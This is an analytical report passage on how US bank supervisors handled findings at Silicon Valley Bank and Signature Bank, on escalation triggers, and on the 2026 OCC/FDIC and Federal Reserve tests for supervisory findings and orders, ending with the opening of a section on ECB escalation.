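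From 2017 until the summer of 2022, SVB's overall rating was a satisfactory 2, and its liquidity rating was 1, the best possible. SVB kept the liquidity rating for more than seven months after examiners found its liquidity management deficient in every area they reviewed.

The delay began with a change of supervisors. SVB passed $100 billion in assets in early 2021 and moved to a more demanding program with a larger, more expert team. The old team was still finishing its annual review and rated the bank satisfactory in May. The new team saw serious problems within months and considered a downgrade that fall, but decided with its managers and staff in Washington that it lacked the evidence to overturn such a recent rating. The Washington staff let the new team skip the 2021 ratings deadline to examine the bank's governance, where it eventually found the evidence.

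GAO dates the downgrade to June 30, 2022, but the bank's board learned of it on July 21 and received the letter on August 17. GAO's reports also give two dates for the start of the MOU. Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco began work on it after telling the board about the downgrade in July. The August letter announced the MOU, and lawyers and supervision staff in Washington joined the drafting late that month. The draft then went back and forth between San Francisco, two divisions in Washington and the California regulator, and they kept it open in case further examinations produced something to add.

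SVB's condition worsened in the meantime. Its stress test at the end of August 2022 showed that it would be about $18 billion short of cash within 30 days of a crisis. In October, its managers changed two assumptions in the test, which cut the 30-day requirement by about $13 billion without raising any money. Supervisors knew about the change and planned to review it in 2023. On December 1, the examination team warned senior officials that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year and that liquidity was the bank's greatest exposure in a recession.

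Examiners paid even less attention to interest rate risk, one of the two risks that destroyed SVB. The bank had been breaching its own limit on long-term interest rate exposure for years, and examiners noticed the breaches in 2020, 2021 and 2022. They raised related weaknesses only as advisories or observations, the lowest, non-binding step of the ladder, or not at all. They issued their first finding on the subject in November 2022 and had put off a full examination until the third quarter of 2023.

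### Signature Bank's record

GAO's 2023 report gives the numbers of matters requiring board attention (MRBAs) and lesser supervisory recommendations that the FDIC issued to Signature each year.

| Examination year | New MRBAs | New recommendations in selected areas | Overall rating | Management | Liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 4 | 5 on governance, 4 on liquidity, 3 on models, 2 on market risk | 2 | 2 | 2 |
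| 2019 | 3 | 18 on liquidity, 12 on market risk | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2020 | 0 | None | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2021 | 0 | 12 on models | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2022 | 2 | 4 on governance; liquidity review unfinished | Not issued | Not issued | Not issued |
| March 11, 2023 | – | – | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Signature still had unresolved problems in 2020, despite the zeros for that year. Recommendations from 2018 about its liquidity stress tests and emergency funding plan were still open when it failed, as was a 2019 MRBA about the same plan. The FDIC Office of Inspector General (2023) counted three open MRBAs and 49 open recommendations. FDIC staff told GAO that managers sometimes reported a problem as fixed when testing showed that it was not. The FDIC then reissued the recommendation without penalizing the bank.

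The FDIC was slow as well as lenient. It often missed its own time targets for letters and annual reports, and in at least one case it held back a finished review because the previous year's report was not out yet. The bank regulation blog bankregblog noted that when Signature failed, the FDIC had still not received a response from Signature's managers to some findings from 2021, partly because it had given the bank extra time to reply.

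Staff shortages explain much of this. In FDIC (2023), a team from outside the agency's supervision division reported that, since 2020, an average of 40% of large-bank examiner posts in the New York office had been vacant or filled by temporary staff. The FDIC never fully staffed its team at Signature between 2017 and 2023, and it finished some reviews late or not at all. But the shortage cannot explain why the agency did so little with the findings it already had. By its own account, it could have lowered the management rating to 3 as early as the second half of 2021, which would probably have lowered the overall rating and supported an enforcement action. According to bankregblog, an analyst at headquarters recommended a further downgrade of one of the bank's ratings in 2022.

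FDIC staff were considering tougher measures that year and expected to take them in the second quarter of 2023. On March 11, with the run under way, the FDIC downgraded Signature's overall rating directly from 2 to 5 and told the bank it intended to take formal action. The bank closed the next day.

### Why the findings did not lead to orders

At both agencies, whether a finding led to an enforcement action depended mainly on the bank's rating. The FDIC typically acted against banks with an overall rating of 3 or worse. The Federal Reserve generally used informal actions for banks rated 3 and formal ones for those rated 4 or 5. As long as SVB and Signature were rated 2, examiners could leave findings open for years without having to justify it. The delay in downgrading the banks therefore did more damage than any single enforcement decision.

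GAO put much of the blame at the Federal Reserve on vague criteria. Examiners had to weigh ten factors, including the number and seriousness of open findings, but had no guidance on how many findings were too many. Federal Reserve officials replied that fixed criteria would leave examiners too little room to deal with new risks. GAO cited a Bank for International Settlements report on the failures, which argued that rules can set a minimum while examiners use their judgment beyond it. That answers the officials' objection well, but vagueness explains only part of the delay. The SVB examiners GAO interviewed generally found the procedures clear. The policy was also quite specific that supervisors should presume an informal action would follow a poor governance rating, known as "Deficient-1", which the parent company received in August 2022. Supervisors followed this presumption but had not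 finished the action almost seven months later.

The Federal Reserve had no deadline at that stage. The governance examination at SVB began in the first quarter of 2022, so the OCC's 180-day target would have required a proposal by the end of September. The pace at SVB was not unusual. GAO found that the Federal Reserve downgraded another large bank in June 2022 but did not place it under an informal action until April 2023, about ten months later.

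Supervisors delayed both the rating and the MOU while they sought agreement and more evidence. Federal Reserve staff told the agency's reviewers that, from about 2018, they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before criticizing one. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, by bankregblog, notes that Michael Barr's cover letter made this shift one of the review's four main conclusions. The evidence needs some caution because, as the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges, staff wrote the review in under seven weeks and with hindsight, although none of them had directly supervised SVB. The reviewers also found no written policy behind the shift, and examiners who have missed something have a reason to blame their superiors. But the abandoned technology MOU of 2021 is a concrete example of the shift. Staff had told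 the bank to expect it, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not support it.

GAO found signs of a separate problem at the FDIC, where managers may have overruled examiners. Examiners for two of the four institutions GAO selected for interviews said managers had substantially changed findings without consulting them. One examiner in charge learned that findings were missing only on seeing the final report. The FDIC objected that these accounts rested on interviews, and GAO did not name the banks, so the accounts can't be used to explain what happened at Signature. At SVB, examiners and managers agreed to postpone the downgrade.

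GAO's remedy for the overruling of examiners is a vetting meeting, in which managers, examiners and specialists discuss a finding before anyone changes it. The OCC and the Federal Reserve hold such meetings for large banks, but the FDIC did not require them. The meetings protect examiners, but they also increase the number of people who must agree, which was part of the problem at SVB. They work best with a time limit and a written record of dissent, so that one doubtful participant cannot delay the decision indefinitely.

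Rotation has a similar drawback. The Federal Reserve and the OCC rotate the people who lead supervision of a large bank every five years, so that they don't grow too close to its managers. The FDIC rotated its examiners in charge but not its case managers, who review examination reports and handle communication with the bank. SVB's record supports rotation, because a new team quickly found what the previous one had missed. But the new team also hesitated to contradict a rating its colleagues had just issued.

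GAO also argued that the Federal Reserve had no enforceable standard for how a bank's board and managers should control risk. The OCC has had one for large banks since 2014, and the FDIC proposed one in October 2023. The Federal Reserve relied on guidance, and under a 2021 rule it does not take enforcement action over breaches of guidance. An enforceable standard might have helped, but supervisors did not use the binding rules they already had. SVB had no chief risk officer for most of 2022, and supervisors decided not to cite this as a violation because the bank was looking for one. The bank was also apparently breaking a rule on its 30-day supply of cash. According to testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), supervisors failed to enforce important standards that they knew SVB was not meeting.

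The same testimony criticized examiners for issuing findings that were "neither prioritized nor appropriately directed" at the risks that caused the bank to fail. The 31 open findings partly support this, since 15 concerned technology, data, security and suppliers, while 10 concerned liquidity, interest rates or the way the bank's leaders managed risk. But 7 of those 15 were MRIAs, so examiners did not regard them as trivial, and failing to control access to a bank's computers is a real problem. Examiners had also identified the liquidity weaknesses 16 months before the failure. The criticism is more convincing for interest rate risk, which was the subject of only one finding.

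Staffing mattered at least as much as the choice of subjects. Supervisors' hours on SVB fell between 2017 and 2019, while the bank was growing rapidly. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General (2023) concluded that the approach to supervising SVB had not evolved with the bank's growth and complexity. A single examiner sometimes covered interest rates, liquidity and the bank's models in two or three weeks.

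### Why prompt corrective action did not apply

In 1991, Congress created prompt corrective action, the system of mandatory steps tied to a bank's capital. More than 1,000 savings institutions had failed in a decade, and more than 1,300 commercial banks had failed or needed help. Congress wanted to make supervisors act before a failing bank caused large losses to the insurance fund.

Neither bank's reported capital was close to the level that triggers the first mandatory step. At the end of 2022, SVB's parent had top-quality capital equal to 12% of its risk-weighted assets, which was above the average for banks of its size. Signature had 10%. Supervisors had long worried less about SVB's management because its financial results were strong, so its reported capital held back their voluntary measures as well as the mandatory ones.

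SVB's capital looked strong partly because of an accounting rule. A bank that intends to hold a bond until it is repaid can record it at roughly what it paid, even if the market price has fallen. SVB had more than $15 billion of unrecorded losses on such bonds. Subtracting them would have wiped out 89% of its top-quality capital, before any tax effect. The rule makes sense for a bank that can wait for repayment, but SVB could do so only as long as its depositors kept their money there.

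Capital is also a late indicator in more typical cases, because a bank can be badly run for years before it records a loss. GAO has criticized the system for this since the 1990s.

### The case for other triggers

GAO recommended in 2011 that the agencies consider mandatory steps based on something other than capital. The agencies set up a working group and raised some of the capital levels, but decided against asking Congress for other triggers. In March 2024, GAO asked Congress to consider requiring such triggers, and suggested interest rate risk, asset concentration, poor management and liquidity as possible measures. GAO argued that they would lead to earlier and more consistent action, while a bank still had time to recover.

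GAO did not propose specific trigger levels, but its data on uninsured deposits suggest how a trigger might have worked. The table shows these deposits as a percentage of total assets.

| End of year | SVB | Signature | Median of 19 peer banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 70.4% | 63.1% | 30.8% |
| 2019 | 73.1% | 65.8% | 30.9% |
| 2020 | 77.8% | 75.6% | 36.1% |
| 2021 | 79.6% | 82.4% | 40.5% |
| 2022 | 72.5% | 72.0% | 32.0% |

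Both banks would have crossed a 60% trigger by the end of 2018, more than four years before they failed. SVB was then about a quarter of its final size. But a good level is easy to choose in hindsight, and the figures do not show how many healthy banks would also have crossed it. The first mandatory step would therefore have to be mild, such as requiring a tested plan for replacing lost deposits or limiting growth until the bank had one.

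Congress had already ordered something similar. Section 166 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the Federal Reserve to set standards for early intervention at large bank holding companies, using liquidity and other forward-looking measures as well as capital. The deadline was January 2012. The Federal Reserve proposed a rule that year but never finished it, and its officials gave GAO several reasons:

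- Other rules already cover much of the ground. Banks must report liquidity shortfalls and submit plans to correct them, for example, and the Federal Reserve can already restrict a bank's growth.
- A bank that expects punishment when its liquid assets fall below a required level may hoard them in a crisis, when it ought to be using them.
- If a trigger depends on a market indicator, traders and lenders who know about it may act in ways that set it off.

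The objection about markets is sound, but it does not apply to a measure taken from a bank's balance sheet. The objection about hoarding is a reason to set the trigger well above the crisis level and keep the first consequence mild. The argument about duplication is the weakest of the three, because a mandatory trigger is meant for supervisors who have a power but hesitate to use it. The Federal Reserve had the power to limit SVB's growth and never used it.

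FDIC officials were more favorable. They told GAO that such triggers would help banks avoid the mistakes behind the recent failures and would cost little to introduce, but warned that the next crisis might have different causes.

SVB's managers responded to a cash shortfall in their stress test by changing the test's assumptions, and in April 2022 they had temporarily removed a breach of their interest rate limit in much the same way. A trigger based on a bank's own model would encourage more such changes. A trigger based on examiners' view of management would be harder to manipulate, but it would depend on a rating, and the ratings came too late at both banks. Triggers based on simple reported figures, such as growth and uninsured deposits, would avoid both problems, though these figures measure risk only crudely.

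Supervisors already have one tool that does not depend on capital, the safety standards in section 39 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. The OCC bases its notices of deficiency on these standards, but supervisors are not required to use them. Federal Reserve officials told GAO that they had not used section 39 to escalate findings, partly because it does not cover holding companies. The FDIC had used it three times between January 2018 and GAO's review.

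### What the agencies changed

The FDIC addressed the problem most directly. On August 29, 2023, it instructed examiners to consider an enforcement action whenever a matter requiring board attention (MRBA) was repeated or remained uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle. An examiner who thinks escalation is unnecessary must explain why in writing to regional managers, who make the decision. If a bank has not addressed an ordinary recommendation by the next cycle, examiners should raise it to at least an MRBA.

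This reverses the usual incentive, because leaving a finding alone now takes more paperwork. At Signature, it would have forced examiners to consider escalating in 2019, when the bank was less than half its later size. It would probably have done less at SVB. SVB's liquidity findings dated from November 2021, so a one-cycle rule would have applied to them only around the end of 2022, when an MOU was already in draft. Older findings could have triggered it sooner, including three on liquidity or risk management that were open at the end of 2019. But of the nine older findings still open when SVB failed, seven were about technology, data or vendors and two about lending.

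The instruction sets no deadline for the written explanation, and managers who prefer to wait can accept the explanation. FDIC officials told GAO in early 2024 that they intended to require escalation instead of asking examiners to consider it, but that November GAO still described the policy as asking examiners only to consider it. The FDIC also had no central record of its ordinary recommendations, so headquarters could not easily check whether examiners were following the new policy.

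GAO made seven recommendations in its two 2024 reports, one of them to Congress. These were the responses to the other six by November 2024:

| Recommendation | Response |
|---|---|
| Federal Reserve: write clearer escalation procedures with measurable criteria | Agreed but had not done it; was considering time limits for complex actions |
| Federal Reserve: decide whether to adopt an enforceable governance standard | Neither agreed nor disagreed; would evaluate its existing standards |
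| Federal Reserve: finish the early intervention rule | Neither agreed nor disagreed; would continue to consider it |
| FDIC: record all recommendations centrally | Agreed |
| FDIC: hold vetting meetings for large banks | Generally agreed |
| FDIC: consider rotating case managers at large banks | Disagreed, arguing that case managers are themselves a safeguard against examiners growing too close to a bank |

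The 2026 rule changes make it harder to turn an old finding into an order, though the OCC and the FDIC say their new definition of an unsafe or unsound practice would cover risks like SVB's. An FDIC examiner who escalates because a finding is a year old can still seek a memorandum of understanding, but a cease-and-desist order requires a violation of law or likely material harm. At Signature, the FDIC did not reach that conclusion until the run had started.

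## The legal tests for issuing a finding or an order

The OCC and the FDIC issued a joint rule on August 27, 2026, which took effect on November 2. It sets one test for an MRA and a stricter one for an unsafe or unsound practice, which the agencies usually need to find before issuing an order against a bank that has broken no law. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule and set out its own tests in an internal memo in April 2026.

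### What the joint rule requires

Both tests in the rule, which the agencies published in the Federal Register (2026), first require that the bank acted, or failed to act, "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation". Banks make money by taking risks, and without this condition an agency could punish a bank for a sensible loan that went bad. A bank can be prudent without matching the best practice among its peers. The agencies refused to list the accepted standards, and they kept the right to call a practice imprudent even if it is widespread.

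The tests differ in how probable the harm must be. An MRA requires conduct that, if continued, "could reasonably be expected to" cause material harm to the bank's financial condition under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions. An unsafe or unsound practice must be "likely to" cause such harm. Under either test, a material risk of loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund can substitute for harm to the bank. Imprudent conduct that has already caused material harm meets both tests.

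Harm to financial condition means losses or other damage to capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. These are all the CAMELS components except management, so under these tests bad management counts only through its effect on the other five or on the risk to the insurance fund.

The agencies did not define "likely" precisely. They explained that harm must be more than speculative or merely possible, but they did not require it to be more likely than not, and they decided against a numerical threshold such as 10% or 51%. They also set no period within which the harm must be likely, although probability depends heavily on the period. A weakness with a 5% chance each year of causing a crippling loss has about a 40% chance of doing so within 10 years, and the chance passes 50% in the 14th year. The agencies said the right period depends on the facts, including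 the size of the possible harm, which gives examiners some room to treat an unlikely but severe harm more seriously than an unlikely minor one.

Examiners must base their judgments on "objective facts and sound reasoning" and explain them to the bank, but they do not have to quantify them.

### How the tests changed

John Horne told Congress in 1966 that imprudent conduct was unsafe or unsound if its "possible consequences" were abnormal risk, loss or damage. Courts have disagreed about how much danger this standard requires. The OCC and FDIC noted in their October 2025 proposal for the rule that some courts applied Horne's words without elaboration. Others required a "reasonably direct effect" on the bank's financial soundness or an abnormal risk of financial loss.

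Two cases in the proposal show the range of court rulings on what counts as an unsafe or unsound practice. In 1981, a federal appeals court found no such practice at a savings association with $75 million in assets that had misrepresented how it calculated interest on loans. The possible loss was $80,000, about 0.1% of assets. In 2018, another appeals court considered the case of a banker who had let a customer overdraw accounts by more than $2 million over two months. The overdrafts at one point equaled nearly 65% of the bank's core capital, and the court found this risky enough to be an unsafe or unsound practice.

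The new definition still requires imprudence, as Horne's did, but the consequences must be likely rather than just possible. Horne also treated abnormal risk as sufficient by itself, while the rule does so only for risk to the insurance fund. Several commenters on the proposal preferred Horne's word "abnormal" to "material", but the agencies replied that "abnormal" would confuse the size of a risk with the imprudence of taking it.

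The standard for MRAs changed more. The OCC could previously issue one for a practice that departed from sound governance, internal control or risk management and had "the potential to adversely affect the bank's condition", a potential that almost any weak control has.

### Tailoring by size and risk

The agencies must adjust both tests to the risk a bank presents, which they judge by its capital structure, complexity, activities, size and other financial factors. As the risk rises, a smaller harm counts as material, examiners may look at narrower parts of the business, and the agencies expect more of the bank. For example, a rise in troubled loans in one business line might justify an MRA at one of the largest banks, while at a community bank examiners might consider only the loan portfolio as a whole.

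Some commenters found this counterintuitive because it lets small banks run proportionately larger risks. For example, a loss equal to 3% of capital could be material at a giant bank and immaterial at a community bank. The agencies refused to publish size bands or thresholds, so a bank cannot work out in advance how large a loss would be material for it. The policy makes good sense for protecting the economy, since the failure of a giant bank does far more damage. It fits less well with the agencies' own statement that dangers to the wider financial system are not the focus of these powers.

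### Violations of law

The agencies can also issue an MRA for an actual violation of a banking or banking-related law, even if it poses no danger to the bank's finances. They count laws on consumer protection and money laundering as banking-related, but not zoning or environmental laws. A tax regulation about forms for depositors counts, but one about forms for the bank's employees does not.

The text of the rule would allow an MRA for any such violation. As a matter of policy, though, the agencies intend to issue one only for a "substantive" violation, which must be of at least one of these kinds:

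- a pattern of violations, or violations that are widespread in the bank or a business line;
- a violation with a more than minimal effect on the bank's finances, the accuracy of its records or its customers;
- a violation that calls for more than minimal repayment to the people it harmed;
- insider misconduct or self-dealing.

"More than minimal" is a lower standard than "material", and the harm to customers need not be financial. But the agencies will not issue MRAs for violations of federal consumer financial law at banks with more than $10 billion in assets, because they read the law as leaving those violations to the CFPB.

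The OCC has proposed to make the restriction to substantive violations legally binding on itself. OCC's *Violations of Laws or Regulations* (2026), issued on the same day as the joint rule, sorts the same criteria into five groups instead of four and calls the remaining violations "technical". Examiners could tell a bank to correct a technical violation but could not prescribe how, according to the accompanying bulletin, OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention for Violations of Laws and Regulations* (2026).

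Under the proposal, repayment to customers would be more than minimal if a few customers were each owed a lot, or if many were each owed a little. A pattern would require more violations at a large bank than at a small one, but a lower error rate would be enough. For instance, 50 errors in 100,000 loans might be a pattern at a large bank, and five errors in 100 loans might be one at a small bank. An effect on the bank's finances would count only if it was direct and predictable. If depositors withdrew money after learning that the bank had made a few loans in breach of flood insurance law, the OCC would generally not treat the loss of deposits as predictable.

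The OCC could still choose to handle a substantive violation as a technical one. The proposal would therefore limit when examiners may issue MRAs without requiring them to issue any. It would change little at first, because the OCC already follows the policy, but a future head of the agency would need a new rulemaking to reverse it.

### The Federal Reserve's tests

Under the April 2026 principles, Federal Reserve staff may issue an MRA or MRIA on safety-and-soundness grounds only for a deficiency that would create "a significant probability of significant harm" to a bank's financial condition if the bank did not correct it in time. For an enforcement action over an unsafe or unsound practice, the test in Guynn and Williams is an "abnormal probability of abnormal harm", where abnormal means substantially higher than normal or significant.

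| | Probability of harm | Severity of harm | Harm that has already happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC and FDIC: MRA | Could reasonably be expected | Material | Enough if material |
| OCC and FDIC: unsafe or unsound practice | Likely | Material | Enough if material |
| Federal Reserve: MRA or MRIA | Significant | Significant | Enough if significant |
| Federal Reserve: unsafe or unsound practice | Abnormal | Abnormal | Enough if abnormal |

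At the OCC and the FDIC, the same harm can support a finding or an order, but an order requires a higher probability of that harm. The Federal Reserve also requires worse harm for an order. Even a weakness almost certain to cause significant harm could not support an order on this ground unless the harm would be worse than significant. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine called this an "abnormal-squared" standard. Two of its partners judged in *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* that the standard met or exceeded both the Horne standard and what many in the industry had sought.

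The Federal Reserve requires less proof than these words suggest. Staff must estimate the probability and severity in good faith, with enough evidence to make the estimate plausible. The memo also describes two outcomes that would clearly be significant harm. One is a loss that leaves the bank below "well capitalized", the highest of the five capital categories, whether its assets are valued at historical cost or at current prices. The other is the loss of a significant amount of cash within a short time. Including current prices is an improvement because SVB's largest losses did not appear in its reported capital.

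The memo is easier to change than the joint rule. The vice chair for supervision can grant exceptions to the tests where the law permits, and the Federal Reserve can rewrite the tests without asking for public comment.

If a bank reports a weakness and promptly starts correcting it, the presumption is that supervisors will issue only an observation. This gives managers a reason to look for problems and disclose them, which supervisors badly need at a large bank, where examiners can't watch everything. But an observation doesn't bind the bank to finish the correction. Staff could presumably issue a finding if the work stalled, though they would first have to notice the delay. The memo applies the presumption only to findings based on safety and soundness, although Davis Wright Tremaine described it as also covering enforcement actions and violations.

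### The gap between a finding and an order

The OCC or the FDIC can issue an MRA for a weakness that could reasonably be expected to cause material harm, even if the harm is not likely. But ignoring an MRA is not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice, so the agency cannot impose a cease-and-desist order on that ground unless the harm becomes likely or happens. Until then, the agency can repeat the finding, lower the bank's rating or seek an MOU. The OCC can also use the separate process under 12 CFR 30.

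There is a similar gap one step lower, between observations and MRAs. If a bank ignores an observation, examiners can raise it to an MRA only if a change in the bank or its environment makes the weakness meet the MRA test. One commenter asked the agencies to treat repeated refusals to address an observation as grounds for an MRA. The agencies replied that banks should decide for themselves whether to make improvements that no MRA or order requires.

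A violation of law is a separate ground for an order under section 8, and the new definition does not affect it, so an agency can go from an MRA about a violation to an order without proving likely financial harm. The FDIC may also issue an MRA if it has told a bank to correct a lesser violation and finds at a later examination that the bank has not done so.

The gap is justified. If disobeying an MRA were enough for an order, an examiner could write a personal opinion into an MRA, and the agency could enforce it without ever showing that the practice was dangerous.

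But a bank's refusal to fix a weakness is also evidence of how dangerous the weakness is. A bank that has ignored a warning for two years is less likely to fix the problem before a crisis than one that started work the next day. The rule leaves some room for this argument because it lets the agencies consider several acts and failures to act together, and it provides only that the "mere" failure to correct an MRA is not unsafe or unsound. A lawyer for the OCC could argue that the original weakness and the long refusal together make harm likely.

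### Three weaknesses under the tests

The OCC and FDIC argue that examiners could have used the new standard for matters requiring attention (MRAs) to flag Silicon Valley Bank's interest rate risk. In their 2025 proposal, they said that examiners could have judged a considerable rise in rates reasonably foreseeable "in late 2022", and that a bank's vulnerability to it could have been grounds for an MRA. The final rule changed this to "throughout 2022". The change matters because the bank received its first finding on interest rate risk in November 2022, less than four months before it failed.

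The argument is convincing for 2022, because a foreseeable outcome need not be the most likely one and SVB had been breaching its own limit on interest rate exposure for years. The argument would be harder to make for 2020 or 2021, when examiners first noticed the breaches. They would have needed objective facts showing that a large rise in rates was foreseeable.

The joint rule would not have applied to SVB, because the Federal Reserve supervised it. Under the Federal Reserve's new principles, the unrecorded losses at the end of 2022 would have been decisive, because subtracting them from its capital would have left the parent far below the well-capitalized level. That would clearly be significant harm and very probably abnormal harm, so staff could have justified an order as well as a finding. But the old standard already allowed a finding, and examiners did not issue one until November,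 so a test that permits early action helps only if supervisors are willing to act.

**Abusive sales targets.** Suppose a very large bank sets sales targets so high that branch staff are tempted to open accounts without customers' consent. Until someone does, there is no violation, and examiners could issue an MRA only if they reasonably expected material financial harm. At Wells Fargo, examiners considered sales practices a low risk because checking accounts don't cause banks to fail. Under the new test, examiners who reasoned that way could probably issue no more than an observation.

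Once employees have opened thousands of accounts, the bank has a pattern of misconduct that harms customers. Whether the OCC can issue an MRA then depends on which law the employees broke. If they broke only federal consumer financial law, the OCC can't act on the violation because the bank is too large. The OCC would need to find a violation of another banking law, perhaps one about the accuracy of the bank's records.

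An order based on an unsafe or unsound practice would be harder still. The unauthorized accounts brought in little money for a bank with almost $2 trillion in assets. The scandal eventually cost Wells Fargo a great deal, but much of that came from penalties and the asset limit. The OCC's proposal on violations would not count a fine as an effect of the violation, because the harm must come from the violation itself. If the agencies took the same view of material harm generally, much of what Wells Fargo lost would not help to prove the case.

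Executives could face a stricter standard than their bank. The agencies dropped individuals from the final rule after commenters pointed out that one person's misconduct would rarely cause material harm to a large bank, so someone could make reckless loans there without consequence and then do the same at a small bank. The older case law therefore still applies to individuals, and an agency could find that an executive had engaged in an unsafe or unsound practice even when it could not make that finding against the bank.

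The OCC and FDIC softened their position on poor cyber security in the final rule. Their original example was deficiencies so severe that they were likely to disrupt a bank's core operations and stop it doing business. The final rule directs examiners to weigh the potential severity and likelihood of material harm, and to consider other controls that reduce the danger. It mentions outdated operating systems and poor patch management (installing security updates) as weaknesses that other controls may not readily offset, since attackers commonly exploit them to steal data or lock up a bank's systems for ransom.

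A bank that runs its payments on unsupported software could therefore expect an MRA. An order would depend on whether a damaging attack was likely, and an attack on any single bank over a short period might not be. The missing time horizon matters most here, because harm can become likely if examiners consider all the years the bank might keep using the software. If the software is current and only the bank's record of updates is incomplete, examiners would ordinarily make an observation.

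Federal Reserve staff would have to show that an attack could cause significant harm before issuing a finding, and abnormal harm before issuing an order. If an attack kept customers from reaching their money, they might withdraw cash rapidly once service returned, which would fit one of the memo's two examples. The theft of customers' data might seriously harm them but barely affect the bank's capital and cash.

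### Had findings become unwritten law?

Banks had complained for years that examiners used findings to impose requirements that were not in any law. In 2018, the American Bankers Association (ABA) and the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, jointly petitioned the agencies for a rule. According to ABA Banking Journal, the agencies agreed not to criticize banks for breaching guidance, but refused to limit criticism to violations of law and demonstrably unsafe practices. The Bank Policy Institute argued in 2024 that Congress had given supervisors broad power to examine a bank but only limited power to make it change. In its view, the legitimate reason to make a bank take less risk is that a bank can keep its profits while passing its losses on to others.

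Republican senators took up the complaint in an August 6, 2025 letter to the heads of supervision at the three agencies, according to Orrick's *Senators pen letter to bank regulators on matters requiring attention* (2025). FindKnowDo's *Senators to Bank Regulators* quotes their objection that banks had to obey MRAs although these were not "explicitly mentioned in any law or regulation". According to Mondaq's account of the letter, they also objected that each agency had invented its own definition without public comment and that banks had no way to challenge the result. The senators wanted to keep MRAs, which they called valuable if used well, but with uniform standards set through public rulemaking and based on real threats to a bank's soundness. They cited SVB as proof that the existing process failed even when examiners had found the right problems.

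Two months later, the OCC's *Defining 'Unsafe or Unsound Practice'* (2025) announced the proposed joint rule. In the proposal, the agencies agreed with much of the criticism and wrote that their expansive use of MRAs had led to a "proliferation of supervisory criticisms" over immaterial defects in procedures and documents.

The agencies disagreed that matters requiring attention (MRAs) lacked a legal basis. In the Federal Register, they traced MRAs to examiners' visitorial powers, the authority to inspect a bank and oversee its affairs, which the Supreme Court has read broadly. They also cited instructions to national bank examiners from 1951, 15 years before Congress created cease-and-desist orders, that described "matters requiring attention" as one of the most important sections of an examination report.

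This history shows that supervisors may tell a bank what is wrong, and that they did so long before they had strong powers to punish it, but not that the bank must obey. The agencies come close to conceding that it need not, since they hold that correction is mandatory but that ignoring an MRA is not in itself unsafe or unsound.

The senators' complaint about public comment mostly no longer applies to the OCC and the FDIC, which considered 36 comments before adopting their published standard. Banks can also appeal an MRA within the agency. The complaint applies better to the Federal Reserve, whose tests remain in a staff memo. Banks have little reason to object while the memo's tests are favorable to them, but a later vice chair could replace it with a stricter memo.

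*Overhauling Bank 'Matters Requiring Attention' Is the Wrong Move*, a 2025 Bloomberg Government commentary, drew a different lesson from the senators' evidence. It argued that regulators should clearly separate MRAs from enforcement actions and bring enforcement actions more proactively. That would have been a better remedy for SVB, where examiners had plenty of findings. The joint rule makes the separation clearer, but it also makes orders harder to justify.

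### Are weak processes early signs of loss?

Banks' trade groups broadly supported the proposal but wanted different changes. The Bank Policy Institute wanted the agencies to adopt it without delay, with some refinements. The American Bankers Association wanted them to exclude isolated or technical incidents, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA offers changes to FDIC, OCC proposed safety and soundness rules* (2025). The agencies refused, reasoning that a single act can sometimes ruin a bank. The community banks' association, ICBA, supported greater transparency in its *Letter to the OCC and FDIC on Proposal* (2025) but warned against limiting examiners' ability to respond to emerging risks.

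Opponents argued that the agencies had misunderstood how banks fail. The Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund, an advocacy group, called governance failures, weak controls and poor emergency funding plans "leading indicators" of trouble. Such weaknesses often explain why a shock turns into a loss or a run. A supervisor who waits until material financial harm is visible may have little time to prevent it.

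Americans for Financial Reform's *Letters to the Regulators* (2025) overstated how narrow the rule is. It described the proposal as limiting MRAs to clear violations and "near-term quantifiable losses". The test for an MRA doesn't require losses to be near-term or quantifiable, and the agencies specifically named poor emergency funding as a weakness that an MRA can cover.

The agencies mainly replied that commenters had asserted a link between weak processes and later losses without demonstrating it, and that the agencies' own supervisory experience did not support it. They added that examiners could still make observations about processes, and could issue an MRA if a weakness met the test. They answered the objection that waiting until harm is "likely" is too late by saying that an MRA is available earlier. This is a good answer only for banks that comply with their MRAs.

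The agencies gave no data for their claim about experience either, and the OCC's proposal on violations cites evidence on the other side. The proposal would allow an MRA for insider abuse of any size, partly because a GAO study found insider abuse at 175 of the banks that failed in 1990 and 1991, or 61% of them. The figure doesn't show how many healthy banks had the same problem, so it can't measure how well insider abuse predicts failure. But the agencies criticized their opponents for not providing this kind of evidence, and it concerns conduct that examiners could have criticized before it caused a material loss.

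The evidence from SVB and Signature differs by process. Examiners had criticized both banks' planning for a loss of deposits well before the runs, which supports the joint rule's opponents. But about half of SVB's open findings were unrelated to the risks that destroyed it, which supports the agencies. Supervisors would need to know which process weaknesses tend to come before losses, and they could find out by comparing their old findings with what later happened to the banks. The joint rule does not commit the agencies to such a study.

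They acknowledge that a narrower MRA standard could delay the discovery of risks and, in extreme cases, contribute to a failure, though they consider this unlikely. The OCC expects banks to save more than $100 million a year from receiving fewer MRAs, or just over $100,000 for each of the 986 institutions it supervises. In March 2023, the FDIC put the cost of Signature's failure at about $2.5 billion. One extra failure of that size would cancel 25 years of savings at $100 million a year.

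## How the European Central Bank escalates

The European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the euro area's largest banks, more than 100 of them, since 2014. Under a system called the Single Supervisory Mechanism, national authorities supervise the smaller banks and contribute staff to the teams that examine the large ones. The ECB's escalation ladder includes a charge that grows each day a bank stays in breach. The ECB can notify the bank of this charge in writing before the deadline to comply.

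### From a finding to a binding decision

An ECB supervisor who identifies a weakness records it as a "finding" and asks the bank to take "measures" to correct it. Supervisors then follow the work until the bank has dealt with the problem. If the bank does too little or takes too long, they may consider binding requirements or enforcement, according to Narring, Catarineu Rabell and colleagues' *Timely remediation for more resilient banks* (2026), an article in the ECB's supervision newsletter. As in the United States, officials use their judgment to decide whether to escalate.

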